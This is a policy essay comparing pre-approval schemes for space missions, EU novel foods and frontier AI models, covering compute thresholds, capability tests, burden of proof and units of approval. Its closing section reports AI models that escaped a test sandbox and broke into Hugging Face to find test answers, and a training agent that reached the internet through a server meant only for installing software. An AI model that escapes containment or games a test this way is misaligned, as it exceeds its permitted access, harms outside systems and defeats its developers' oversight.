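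Splitting the catch-all between two departments left it unclear which one should approve a mission that combined activities, such as a space tug that could deliver fuel to one satellite and then inspect another for damage. The White House plan allowed "relatively trivial" extra activities and told the two departments to agree on guidance for the rest. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that companies would need licenses from several departments. His committee approved the House bill 21 to 17, strictly on party lines (*House Committee Clears Commercial Space Bill on Partisan, But Friendly, Vote*, 2023), but the bill went no further.

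Swope noted that all sides by then accepted the need for mission authorization. They could not agree on who would run it or how strict it would be. This problem is predictable with catch-alls, because an activity that belongs to no agency could plausibly be assigned to several, and each has allies in Congress.

President Trump bypassed Congress in August 2025 with Executive Order 14335, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025). It told the Commerce Department to propose individual authorizations for activities that Article VI covers but that are "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". The order excluded human spaceflight, but the Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists inhabitable space stations among the activities the office might certify, along with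 satellite servicing, orbital data centers, manufacturing and work on the Moon. Perhaps the office means to certify the stations but not the people in them. It has promised to define the eligible activities when the program starts.

The resulting Space Commerce Certification is voluntary because the office relies on its existing power to promote the space industry, which doesn't let it forbid anything. A company that doesn't take part still needs only the older licenses. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) concludes that the certificate may help companies deal with the agencies but "does not appear to be a complete solution."

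### Residue, date and technique

The American proposals all define novel space activities as those that existing licenses don't cover. This definition doesn't go out of date, because it automatically includes activities nobody has imagined yet. But its boundaries depend on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. *White House Reveals Its Mission Authorization Plan for Novel Space Activities* describes how Northrop Grumman's predecessor company prepared a spacecraft to dock with an aging satellite and extend its life. The company needed a remote-sensing license because the cameras that would look for the satellite could also see Earth. If holding that license exempted a mission from review as a novel activity, nobody would review the docking, which is the risky part. The 2023 White House plan avoided this by excluding only missions that *solely* observed Earth.

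The EU defines novel foods by date and category. Under the 2015 regulation, a food is novel if people in the Union hardly ate it before 15 May 1997, when the first novel food law took effect, and it belongs to at least one of ten categories. These include food from animals, food from cell cultures and food made by new processes that significantly change its composition. Additives and genetically modified foods have their own laws. The date is arbitrary but fixed, and a company can look for evidence of what people ate before it. If the company is still unsure, it must ask the country where it first wants to sell the food, which normally has four months to answer.

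Under the original law, a food needed approval only if it met both parts of the definition. A French company called Entoma sold whole mealworms, locusts and crickets for people to eat, and in 2016 the Paris police authorities suspended the sales because the insects had no approval. Hardly anyone in Europe had eaten them before 1997, so they were new by date. But the law's category for animals covered "food ingredients isolated from animals", and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whole insects did not fit that description and were therefore outside the law. By then the 2015 regulation had closed this gap for later products.

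Gene drives need approval in the EU because of how scientists make them. EU law defines a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. A mosquito with an engineered gene drive fits that definition, so lawmakers did not have to foresee gene drives to cover them. Developers also know from the start of laboratory work that the rule applies.

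The weakness of defining activities by technique is that technique is only loosely related to risk. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mother to offspring. Infected males cannot reproduce normally with uninfected females, which gives infected females an advantage, so the infection can spread through a wild population much as a gene drive does. In 2011 researchers in Australia released mosquitoes they had infected with *Wolbachia* to stop them from transmitting dengue, and the infection took over among the local mosquitoes. Australia's gene technology regulator did not treat the released mosquitoes as genetically modified, because nobody had changed their genes. The agency that approves pesticides and veterinary medicines reviewed them instead. Yet a definition based on technique does cover a genetically modified crop, even one that could not survive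 a season outside its field.

### Definitions for AI models

Requiring approval for every activity that no other rule covers would be nearly useless for AI. Space agencies already license most of what spacecraft do, so such a requirement would cover little else in space. Few American laws apply to general-purpose AI models as such, so the same requirement for AI would cover even a student's homework project. A rule limited to the most dangerous models has to define which those are, and governments have mainly considered a relative definition, a threshold for training compute and a test of capability.

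The simplest rule would use a relative definition and cover whichever models are at the frontier at the time. It would resemble the novel food rule, but with a cutoff date that keeps moving, which causes problems. Some model is always at the frontier, so the best model would need approval even in a year when it was harmless. The rule would also stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose a model that can help amateurs break into power stations is the best in the world in January and the tenth best in December. Power stations may be no harder to attack by then, but a new model that was equally skilled at this would no longer need approval.

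Developers could not plan around the definition either, because whether a model is at the frontier at launch depends on what competitors release while it is being trained. Lawmakers could set a fixed date, as the EU did for food, and require approval for any model more capable than those available on, say, 1 January 2026. That would stop dangerous models from dropping out of coverage, but the number of covered models would grow every year as ordinary developers passed the 2026 level. The authority would also have to decide whether a model that is better at chemistry but worse at hacking counts as "more capable".

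**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the earlier federal threshold and the one in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 were both 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. These thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and safety testing rather than a requirement to wait for government approval, but an approval law could use the same numbers.

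The attraction is that a developer can work out the answer before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

*C ≈ 6 · N · D*

where *C* is the compute, *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European line and below the American one.

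A compute threshold can miss a capable model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 shows. R1 was built from DeepSeek's V3, which used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason through problems and released the result as R1 in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and programming. A European-style threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 but probably not R1, even though R1 was stronger at those tasks. It would still cover Llama 3.1 today, although much better models now exist.

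De Mooy gives three reasons to expect such mistakes. Developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, better algorithms need less compute for the same result, and a little additional training can change what a finished model can do. The second reason alone would make any fixed threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and more weak models that were trained inefficiently. Like the gene drive rule, a compute threshold classifies a product by how it was made and only indirectly by what it can do.

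Executive Order 14409 bases coverage on what a model can do, as measured by a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. It therefore treats a small, efficient model the same as a large, inefficient one with the same cyber capabilities, and a dangerous model remains covered when a better one appears.

The benchmark can still miss dangerous models. It measures hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that helped people make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. A test also shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a later user with better tools may get it to do more. De Mooy argues that risk increasingly comes from groups of models that share tools and information. Each model in such a group might pass separately. The benchmark can also be too strict, because it doesn't account for how the developer will deploy the model. A strong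 hacking model crosses the line whether it is released to the public or only to a dozen vetted defenders, even though the smaller release may not need much scrutiny.

The greatest weakness of case-by-case pre-approval is that developers cannot predict whether a model will need approval. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". But a company cannot get an answer until it has a model to test, and by then it may have spent heavily on training. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict coverage before a training run ends. For decades, export-control rules have published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that trigger a license, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

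It is reasonable to keep the exact test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to fail them. But this does not justify hiding which abilities matter or roughly what level of ability is too high. For instance, regulators could tell companies that the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, without revealing any test question.

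De Mooy's recommendation of a published screen followed by a capability test is probably the most workable arrangement. The screen can be a low compute threshold, because crossing it would only trigger a test. A harmless model would be delayed but would not need approval. The government could also follow the novel food rules and commit to answering any uncertain developer by a fixed date. A low threshold would still miss some efficient models and would have to account for later training, so the authority would also need the power to call in a model below the threshold when evidence of danger appears. That power would reduce certainty for small developers, but far less than a test kept secret by the government would.

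### Escaping the net

A rule can define perfectly which activities need approval and still not apply to the people who carry them out. In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian startup. Each was about 10 centimeters square and less than 3 centimeters thick, and the agency feared that the radar network that tracks objects in orbit would lose them, leaving other spacecraft unable to avoid them. An Indian rocket took them to orbit anyway the next month.

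In 2016, the Office of Science and Technology Policy pointed out that payload reviews covered only payloads launched from the United States, which gave companies that wanted to avoid review a reason to buy their launches elsewhere. Its draft law would have applied to Americans wherever they launched, and to missions they carried out through "any subsidiary or affiliate". The 2018 House bill was looser because it exempted activities that another treaty member had authorized. Under that bill, a company could have looked for a country with an easier process, although that country would then have taken on responsibility under the treaty.

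The FCC could not bring back the four satellites Swarm had launched despite its refusal, but it could still punish Swarm, an American company that used radio and needed licenses for its future satellites. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. The agency later licensed a much larger group of its satellites. The threat of losing those later licenses probably mattered more than the fine.

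An American AI developer that released a model through a foreign subsidiary would be in a similar position. If the approval law applied to the company and its affiliates, the government could penalize it at home. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights is much harder to reach. Swarm needed American licenses for its future satellites, but DeepSeek needs no comparable license, and once the weights of R1 were public, anyone in the United States could download them. The government's present framework does not try to restrict open models after release, so it examines only models that a developer could withdraw.

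A law could instead regulate use within the country. In the EU, for example, an importer needs approval to sell a novel food no matter where it comes from. Congress could similarly forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model and other businesses from building products on it. The cloud company would then have to apply for approval, probably without the developer's records of how the model was trained. Large firms would mostly obey, but a criminal running the model on a few rented computers would not, and a hacker abroad would have no reason to.

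How much this weakens approval depends on how far foreign open models trail the models that need permission. If they are a year behind in hacking, holding back an American model gives defenders up to a year to repair their systems. If they are equally capable, as Anthropic's tests suggested they were on the task that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, a refusal mostly moves customers to a model that no American authority has examined.

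## How an application is decided

The outcome of an application can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Prior approval usually puts it on the applicant, but under a presumption of approval the authority must approve unless it establishes a listed reason to refuse. The EU's law on novel foods puts the burden on the applicant, while the US plan for certifying space missions presumes approval. The choice matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often is for something nobody has tried before.

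### The American space certificate

The Office of Space Commerce proposes a short application with no fee, because many applicants are small companies without compliance teams. The company proves that it is American, gives the date and place of launch, and describes the spacecraft and what it will do, including where and for how long. It also promises to obey the conditions in its certificate and attests that the spacecraft is not a weapon. Depending on the mission, the Office may ask for more, including whatever the FAA or the FCC would need to waive part of its own review. But the listed requirements include no general duty to prove that the mission is safe.

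The review period starts when the application is complete. The Office makes basic checks on the company and at the same time sends the application to other agencies. The State Department looks at treaties and foreign policy, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) at national security, and NASA at the safety of government spacecraft. Each agency has 30 days and, within the first 10, may ask for up to two 30-day extensions.

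The commerce secretary may refuse a certificate on only four grounds:

- The company is unlikely or unable to keep its commitments.
- The mission could harm national security.
- The mission could make the United States break its international obligations, or could damage its foreign relations.
- The mission could create unacceptable dangers to space operations, to property or to the public.

For the last three, the mission must have both "a likelihood and capacity" to do the harm, and the secretary must first consider whether conditions in the certificate could reduce the danger enough.

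An agency that wants a refusal or a condition must explain why in writing. It must show that the risk is specific and compelling, that the refusal or condition would be effective against it, that the government currently has no other way to deal with it, and that no less restrictive measure is available. "Generalized concerns" alone cannot block a certificate. The law firm Pillsbury reads the proposal to mean that an agency's silence counts as no objection. The Office doesn't say this, but silence has the same effect because objections must arrive in writing within the review period.

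When agencies disagree, officials take the dispute to increasingly senior staff, then the agencies' deputy heads, and then the secretaries. If the secretaries cannot agree, the president decides. The commerce secretary normally has 120 days to rule on an application and can add 60 days for such a dispute. The Office wants these steps to prevent a dispute between agencies from blocking an application without a formal refusal.

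### A refueling mission with one objection

Suppose a company wants to dock with an aging communications satellite and refuel it. The planned route passes near a military satellite, and the Department of War worries that the docking cameras could photograph it.

| Day | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files a complete application and the Office circulates it | The 120 days begin |
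| 8 | The Department of War asks for both extensions | Day 10 |
| 85 | The department objects in writing and asks for a refusal | Day 90 |
| 92 | The company offers a longer route; the department accepts it but also wants a veto over every maneuver | None |
| 115 | The deputies fail to agree, so the commerce secretary extends the review | Day 120 |
| 150 | The two secretaries fail to agree and turn to the president | None |
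| 172 | The president rejects the veto, and the commerce secretary certifies the mission on condition that it takes the longer route | Day 180 |

The department has a strong case for a refusal on most parts of the test. It can name the satellite and the cameras, a refusal would keep the cameras away, and the military may have no good way to hide a satellite in orbit. But the longer route would also keep the cameras away and is less restrictive. The department can then argue only for the veto, which the company says would prevent it from promising its customer a date.

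If no agency had wanted more time or raised an objection, the secretary could have certified the mission soon after day 30. A company that dislikes a condition has 21 days to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has 60 days to answer, so this case could run to day 253. The secretary would probably not change much, because the president had just settled the dispute.

The proposal sets no consequence for a missed deadline. Unlike the House bill of 2023, it does not grant automatic approval, so a company that has heard nothing by day 181 still has no certificate.

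### Voluntary, and not yet binding

These deadlines are still only a plan, and the Office says the proposal does not bind the public or the Office itself. In August, the Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) invited American companies to submit missions for a pilot by 5 October. The Office said it would be "highly selective" and would favor missions that matter to the industry and are likely to happen. In November it chose four companies, asked them to comment on a draft application form, and then published the form for public comment. It was still evaluating the four missions at that point.

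The pilot's terms are weaker than the proposal's. A pilot certificate has "no direct legal effect", and the companies still have to meet every FAA and FCC requirement separately. The Office also keeps full discretion to grant or refuse a certificate, so the presumption of approval does not bind it during the pilot. The four missions may show whether the form's questions are sensible and whether agencies can meet a deadline. They will show less about the presumption, which matters most when officials want to refuse.

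A mission that held the older licenses could go ahead even if the Office refused it a certificate. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026) gives the example of Earendil-1, a satellite intended to reflect sunlight toward Earth. The FCC licensed it after stating that concerns about the satellite's purpose were outside the agency's jurisdiction. The operator of a similar satellite could choose not to apply for a certificate. Taylor Jordan, the Office's director, acknowledged to a House subcommittee in July that filling the gap completely may require powers that only Congress can give.

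The Office's plan to bypass Congress has also drawn legal criticism. Freeman (2026) argues in *Cleared For Launch* that it appears to circumvent the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. The Office would instead work out its requirements through individual applications. It replies that the scheme may not need ordinary rulemaking because it is voluntary and companies can still use the existing licensing processes.

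Freeman, a lawyer at Adams and Reese, finds two weaknesses in that reply. First, most regulation applies to activities people choose to undertake, such as launching rockets, so a voluntary activity can still need proper rules. Second, the Office justifies the certificate by saying that existing processes don't cover these missions, so it is odd to offer those processes as the alternative. A company that failed to get a certificate could use both points in court. In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Freeman says it would therefore be safer for Congress to authorize the scheme specifically than for the Office to rely on its general duty to promote the industry.

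The criticism is probably premature for the pilot, because courts generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences. It would be much stronger if other agencies made the certificate a requirement of their own licenses. For instance, the Office suggests that the FCC could waive its orbital debris rules and instead require the licensee to hold a certificate and comply with it. The licensee could then face FCC penalties for breaking conditions that no agency had put out for public comment.

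Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that a scheme meant to streamline regulation may end up adding to it. The pilot does add to it, because companies go through the new process as well as all the old ones. Whether this continues depends on the FAA and the FCC, which have not committed to waiving any of their own reviews.

### The EU's novel food procedure

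The EU's procedure is binding law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), nobody may sell a novel food until the European Commission has added it to a list of authorized foods, called the Union list. An application normally goes through five steps:

1. **Application.** The company describes the food, its composition and how it makes it, and proposes conditions of use. It must also supply scientific evidence that the food is safe for people to eat.
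2. **Validation.** The Commission checks that the food falls under the law and that the application contains the required information. The regulation sets no number of days for this check and leaves the details to separate rules. The Commission then has a month to forward the application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).
3. **Safety opinion.** EFSA has nine months from receiving a valid application. It publishes the file, apart from confidential details, and considers whether the food is safe in the proposed uses and, where appropriate, whether it is as safe as comparable foods already on sale.
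4. **Draft decision.** The Commission has seven months from the publication of EFSA's opinion to send a draft authorization to a committee of the member states. It can also end the procedure at any stage if it thinks approval is unjustified, but it must give the applicant its reasons.
5. **Vote.** The committee needs a qualified majority to approve the draft, which means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

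If EFSA needs more data, it can consult the company, set a period for the answer and add that period to the nine months, unless the Commission objects within eight working days. The Commission can extend the fourth step in much the same way if it needs information about how to manage a risk. In exceptional circumstances, it can also extend either deadline on its own initiative.

The legal limits for forwarding the file, EFSA's opinion and the Commission's draft add up to 17 months, compared with at most six for the space certificate. That total excludes validation, any pauses in the clock and the vote, and real applications usually take longer. The seven-month limit applies only to the Commission's submission of a draft, and the regulation sets no deadline for giving the company a final answer.

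Deadlock favors refusal as well. The 55% threshold requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states. If 14 vote for a food and the rest abstain, the committee delivers no opinion and the Commission may not adopt the draft. The Commission can then amend the text or take it to an appeal committee. If that committee also deadlocks, the Commission may approve the food. In the American plan, an unresolved dispute goes to one person who can settle it.

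The Commission also has much more discretion to refuse approval than the commerce secretary would have. It must consider whether the food would mislead consumers, and whether a food that replaces another would leave people worse nourished. It takes account of the precautionary principle, which lets officials act against a possible danger before scientists have established whether it exists. It can also weigh "other legitimate factors", which the regulation does not list.

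### When the evidence is missing

Imagine that the refueling company uses a new kind of fuel valve, and nobody knows whether it will leak in orbit. NASA would like more tests. But NASA would find it hard to present uncertainty about a new valve as a specific and compelling risk, and it cannot show that the mission is likely to cause harm. The secretary would therefore have to certify the mission, perhaps on condition that the company watches for leaks.

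Suppose a company wants to sell protein from a fungus nobody has eaten before, but never supplies the study of allergic reactions that EFSA requests. When the extra time runs out, EFSA must write its opinion from the information it has. If that information doesn't establish that the protein is safe, the company hasn't met its burden of proof, and the protein stays off the market until someone pays for the study.

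The EU regulation requires applicants to submit evidence. The Commission may approve a food only if it poses no safety risk "on the basis of the scientific evidence available", and without the duty to submit evidence, a food that nobody had studied might seem to meet that condition. But once one company has paid for the studies, its competitors could use them to get approval for the same food. The regulation therefore lets an applicant ask for five years in which later applicants cannot rely on its new data without permission.

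The defaults also determine who suffers when the reviewer is short of staff. Aerospace America reported from the July hearing that the White House had asked Congress for $11 million for the Office of Space Commerce in the 2027 fiscal year, an 80% cut. Both chambers' spending bills would give it far more. Jordan told lawmakers that the certificate would need little administration because other agencies would provide expertise. If those agencies are busy too, they will fail to raise some objections and risky missions will go ahead. If EFSA were equally short of staff, the approval of safe foods would be delayed.

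EU lawmakers made authorization the default for some novel foods, those with a tradition of use outside the Union, because there is already some evidence that they are safe. A company can choose this quicker route if it can document that a significant number of people in at least one country have eaten the food as part of their customary diet for at least 25 years. The Commission passes the company's notice to EFSA and the member states, which have four months to raise safety objections with reasons. If nobody objects, the Commission must authorize the food. A single reasoned objection from EFSA or any member state blocks this route, and the company must then apply for a fuller review, in which EFSA has six months and the Commission three.

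### Which default suits a disputed AI model

A simple calculation shows when each default makes sense. Let *p* be the probability, on present evidence, that an activity is harmful. Let *H* be what society loses if the authority approves a harmful activity, and *B* what it loses if the authority refuses a harmless one. Approval is the better bet when

*p · H < (1 − p) · B*, or equivalently *p < B / (B + H)*

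If a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal would cause equal losses, the authority should approve whenever harm is less likely than not. If a wrongful approval would cause 99 times the loss, the authority should approve only when the probability of harm is below 1%.

The space proposal leaves "likelihood" undefined. If officials read it as more likely than not, they will approve missions with up to a 50% chance of harm. That threshold is far too lenient for most missions that could destroy another satellite, and even more so for an AI model that could help amateurs shut down a power grid. Officials could read the word as meaning a lower probability, but the four-part test would still require them to identify a specific risk. Applicants can usually try again, so a refusal often only delays the activity, which makes *B* smaller and strengthens the case for caution.

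Even so, there is a good case for presuming approval. In *Written Testimony of Taylor Jordan* (2026), Jordan argues that uncertainty about permission keeps investors away from new industries, and that the government should have to justify a "no" instead of making innovators "beg for a 'yes.'" Jordan also warns that companies may move abroad if oversight becomes oppressive. The argument about the burden of proof is stronger for AI than for space. EFSA can judge a food in the amounts people are expected to eat, but a general-purpose model's uses are not limited in this way. A developer who had to prove that its model was safe in every use would never finish, because an official could always think of another test.

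A presumption of approval would also have made the government explain itself in the Fable 5 case. The Amazon report described a fairly specific risk to officials. But Anthropic found that competing models could do the same, which casts doubt on whether restricting one model was effective. The classifier Anthropic later trained suggests a less restrictive measure was available. Unless officials had classified evidence of something worse, the four-part test would probably have led to a condition on the model's safeguards instead of controls that took it offline worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who imposed those controls, was promoting the space certificate six weeks later. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* quotes him as saying that its presumption of approval would "keep regulations out of the way".

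The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. A developer has the model, the training records, and the staff and computers to run tests, while the authority sees what the developer shows it. Under a presumption of approval, a developer gains nothing by investigating a danger that officials have not thought of, because a missing test cannot count against it. If the developer has to prove its case, a missing test delays the launch, so the developer has a reason to run it. A requirement that officials make specific objections is also hard to meet when a model's abilities are new. Before anyone has misused a model in a particular way, a reviewer may have good reason to worry but be unable to say which system an attacker would target.

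The US reviews of 2026 had no clear default. Officially, OpenAI needed no permission to launch GPT-5.6, but in practice it waited for an answer, as the maker of a novel food would. The review had no published grounds for refusal and no deadline. That combination is hard to defend under either theory.

The developer of a model with dangerous abilities should bear the burden of proof, but the law should limit what the developer has to prove. For instance, the law could require evidence that skilled testers, given a set amount of time and computing power, could not get the released version to break into a well-defended network. This test is demanding, but a developer can complete it. Lawmakers could combine this burden with the better parts of the space proposal, such as a short list of grounds for refusal, written reasons and fixed deadlines.

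A process like the EU's for traditional foods could suit a model that appears no more dangerous than models already in wide use. The developer would notify the authority and could launch unless officials raised a reasoned objection within a few weeks. No AI model has close to the 25 years of use that the EU process requires, and a year without a known disaster is much weaker evidence of safety, since some harms are slow to appear or hard to trace. But refusing such a model would achieve less, because people who wanted to misuse it could use existing models instead.

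Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Automatic approval, as in the 2023 House bill, would protect developers from officials who stall, but it would also allow the most dangerous models to be released whenever a difficult review ran late. It would be safer to let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date, and to keep the model unreleased until the authority decides.

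## What counts as one case

An approval has to describe what it covers precisely enough that anyone can check later whether the company is still doing the same thing. A space mission has a flight plan, and a novel food has a specification of its composition and production process. Both can stay the same for years. A deployed AI model changes much more often. Its developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools, rewrite the instructions it receives before every conversation, let it work longer without supervision, or offer it to new customers.

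Only retraining changes the model's weights. If the law approved a particular set of weights, a developer could make all the other changes without new approval, even though some of them matter more than a round of retraining. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions may not be harmless when the same weights control a company's email. Approving a model by name would have a similar problem. When Claude Fable 5 came back in July 2026 after the export controls, it had the same name but a new classifier, so a verdict on "Fable 5" from June would have been about a different product.

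### How other regulators handle change

The Office of Space Commerce proposes to certify missions, and one application can cover several spacecraft if the company can say in advance what they will do. Once certified, the company must give "timely notice" of any material change, such as a change to the mission's design, its ownership or a system that safety depends on. The Commerce Department then decides whether to amend the certificate or require a new one. The proposal sets no deadline for that decision and doesn't say whether the company must wait for it. A company may be unable to wait if a satellite's thruster has just failed. An AI developer can usually delay a change, so a law for AI could require notice beforehand.

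EU food law once tied each approval to a company. Under the 1997 regulation, a competitor that wanted to sell an authorized food had to apply as well, or show that its version was substantially equivalent. The 2015 regulation made authorizations generic. Once a food is on the Union list, any company may sell it if it meets the listed specification and conditions, unless the first applicant still has exclusive use of its data. The conditions can be narrow. In 2009 the EU authorized chia seeds only in bread products, at up to 5%, and companies could not add them to breakfast cereals until another decision in 2013.

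Generic approval would suit AI in one respect, because one approval could cover every seller of the same weights with the same safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The approval could not cover a rival's model of similar size and design. A laboratory can check that two companies' chia seeds have the same composition, but nobody can yet write a specification for a model's weights that would guarantee that another model meeting it was equally safe.

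Medical software is a closer comparison because, as the National Law Review points out, AI may by design need repeated adjustment. To allow for this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan can cover even significant changes that would otherwise need separate authorization, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

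Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover retraining the software to look for tumors.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for faster versions, new office tools and minor retraining. The conditions might be that the model's score on a hacking test stays below an agreed level and that its safeguards still block at least an agreed share of attacks. A plan works less well for a major new version. The stroke software has one job and one measure of success, but developers usually launch a new general-purpose model because it can do more, and they can't list in advance everything it will be able to do.

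The plan would also need a fixed point of comparison, which should be the last version that the authority reviewed in full. If the developer instead compared each update with the previous version, and could raise the hacking score by 5% each time without a new review, ten updates could compound to an increase of about 63%.

### One developer's releases in 2026

Anthropic's releases show how much the choice of unit matters. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) contain 93 dated entries from 1 January to 9 November. Most concern matters such as billing and sign-in, which no safety authority would need to examine. Anthropic launched 16 named models on 13 of those dates. Three of the launches paired a Fable model with a Mythos model that shares the same underlying capabilities, so the 16 models can reasonably be counted as 13 new versions.

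Anthropic also changed what its existing models could do. Those notes and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps record at least nine changes that widened where Claude could act or let it work with less supervision:

- 25 February: tasks that run on a schedule
- 23 March: control of a subscriber's own computer, including opening files and clicking
- 8 April: a hosted service that runs Claude as an autonomous agent
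- 23 June: tasks that colleagues hand over in Slack, a workplace chat app
- 7 July: work that continues after the user closes their laptop
- 7 July: sending email and editing files in Microsoft 365
- 19 August: a tool for operating a web browser inside other companies' products
- 9 October: programs that Claude writes to run many agents on one job
- 5 November: access to users' bank, credit card and loan accounts

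The number of approvals depends on which of these events counts as a new case.

| Unit of approval | What requires a new approval | Approvals | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Each new generation | 5 | 63 days |
| Version | Each launch | 13 | 24 days |
| Use | Each version, separately for each use | 80 | 4 days |

The count of five treats a change after the decimal point as an update. The five cases are Mythos Preview, Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, and Haiku 5.5, which counts because its predecessor was Haiku 4.5. The count of 80 consists of 13 approvals for ordinary conversation, nine for the new uses when they first appear, and 58 for later versions, each of which needs approval for every use that already exists. That total may be too high, because it assumes each new version takes over all the earlier uses. But the list has only nine uses, and an authority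 that judged medical or legal advice separately would have many more cases.

Approval by generation is too easy to avoid because the developer chooses the model's name. Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Fable 5, and two months later described Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of the newer Fable 5.1 on most work. An authority that relied on version numbers would have treated Opus 5.5 as an update to Opus 5. Approval by use would give the authority too many applications, most of them raising nearly the same question about the same model.

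The version is probably the best unit, but 13 full reviews would still be a lot. If officials took the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for each review and did them one at a time, they would need 390 days to review what one company launched in 313 days.

The authority could shorten the list by exempting from full review any version whose results on the danger tests are no worse than those of a version it has already approved for the same customers. At least four of the 13 (Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) launched when Anthropic already offered the public a similar or stronger model. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at something dangerous, so Anthropic would still have to run the tests. But officials could check the results much faster than they could do a full review.

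### Where the gate should stand

An authority could require approval before a developer trains a model, before the developer's staff use it, before partners get it, or before the public does. Requiring approval earlier can prevent more harm, but it gives the authority less to examine. Before training, the authority can examine only a plan for the model. Just before public release, it can examine a nearly finished product, but the developer's staff may already have been using it for months.

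*Certified Safe* was an early proposal for using several gates. It divides a model's life into five phases, and the developer needs the regulator's agreement to move from one to the next:

1. **Ideation.** The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. Only projects above a threshold continue through the process.
2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its training data, predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training, and shows that its safety measures and data centers are adequate.
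3. **Training.** The developer tests saved copies of the model along the way. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it must revise its forecast, and the regulator can pause the training. Meanwhile the two sides agree on what the finished model must satisfy and which experiments would prove it.
4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
5. **After deployment.** The developer follows a document that states where it may deploy the model and which safety and security measures it must keep up.

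Aircraft certification, the model for this process, has exact requirements. For instance, a plane's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Regulators add special conditions for unusual designs; the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* recommends making AI requirements as specific as possible, but acknowledges that writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments for it are among the hardest problems.

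The scheme cleverly gives developers a reason to forecast capabilities accurately. A developer that predicts too much capability has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and one that predicts too little risks a pause. The planning need not add much delay, because training takes several months anyway. But the forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly, a limitation acknowledged in the proposal.

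The proposal also assumed that a developer would release a new generation every one or two years. It requires approval for each model but not for products built on it, so most of Anthropic's nine new uses would not start a new case. Even so, five generations in just over ten months would create far more work at the approval gates than the proposal allowed for, and counting each of the 13 versions as a case would create even more.

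*Certified Safe* proposes regulating training largely to prevent model theft. It says a first version of the law might cover only release, with approval before training added once models became more attractive targets. In 2026 developers discovered that unreleased models could attack outsiders during tests, a more immediate danger than theft.

### Accidents during testing

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it simulated systems to break into. They usually turn off the safeguards that customers' versions have, because they want to know what the underlying model can do. In July, OpenAI models taking such a test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a research prototype "never intended for public release", according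 to OpenAI (2026).

The prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion, but the problem began during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 26 May an agent in a training run reached the internet through a server meant only for installing software. A team at OpenAI noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not realize how serious the problem was.

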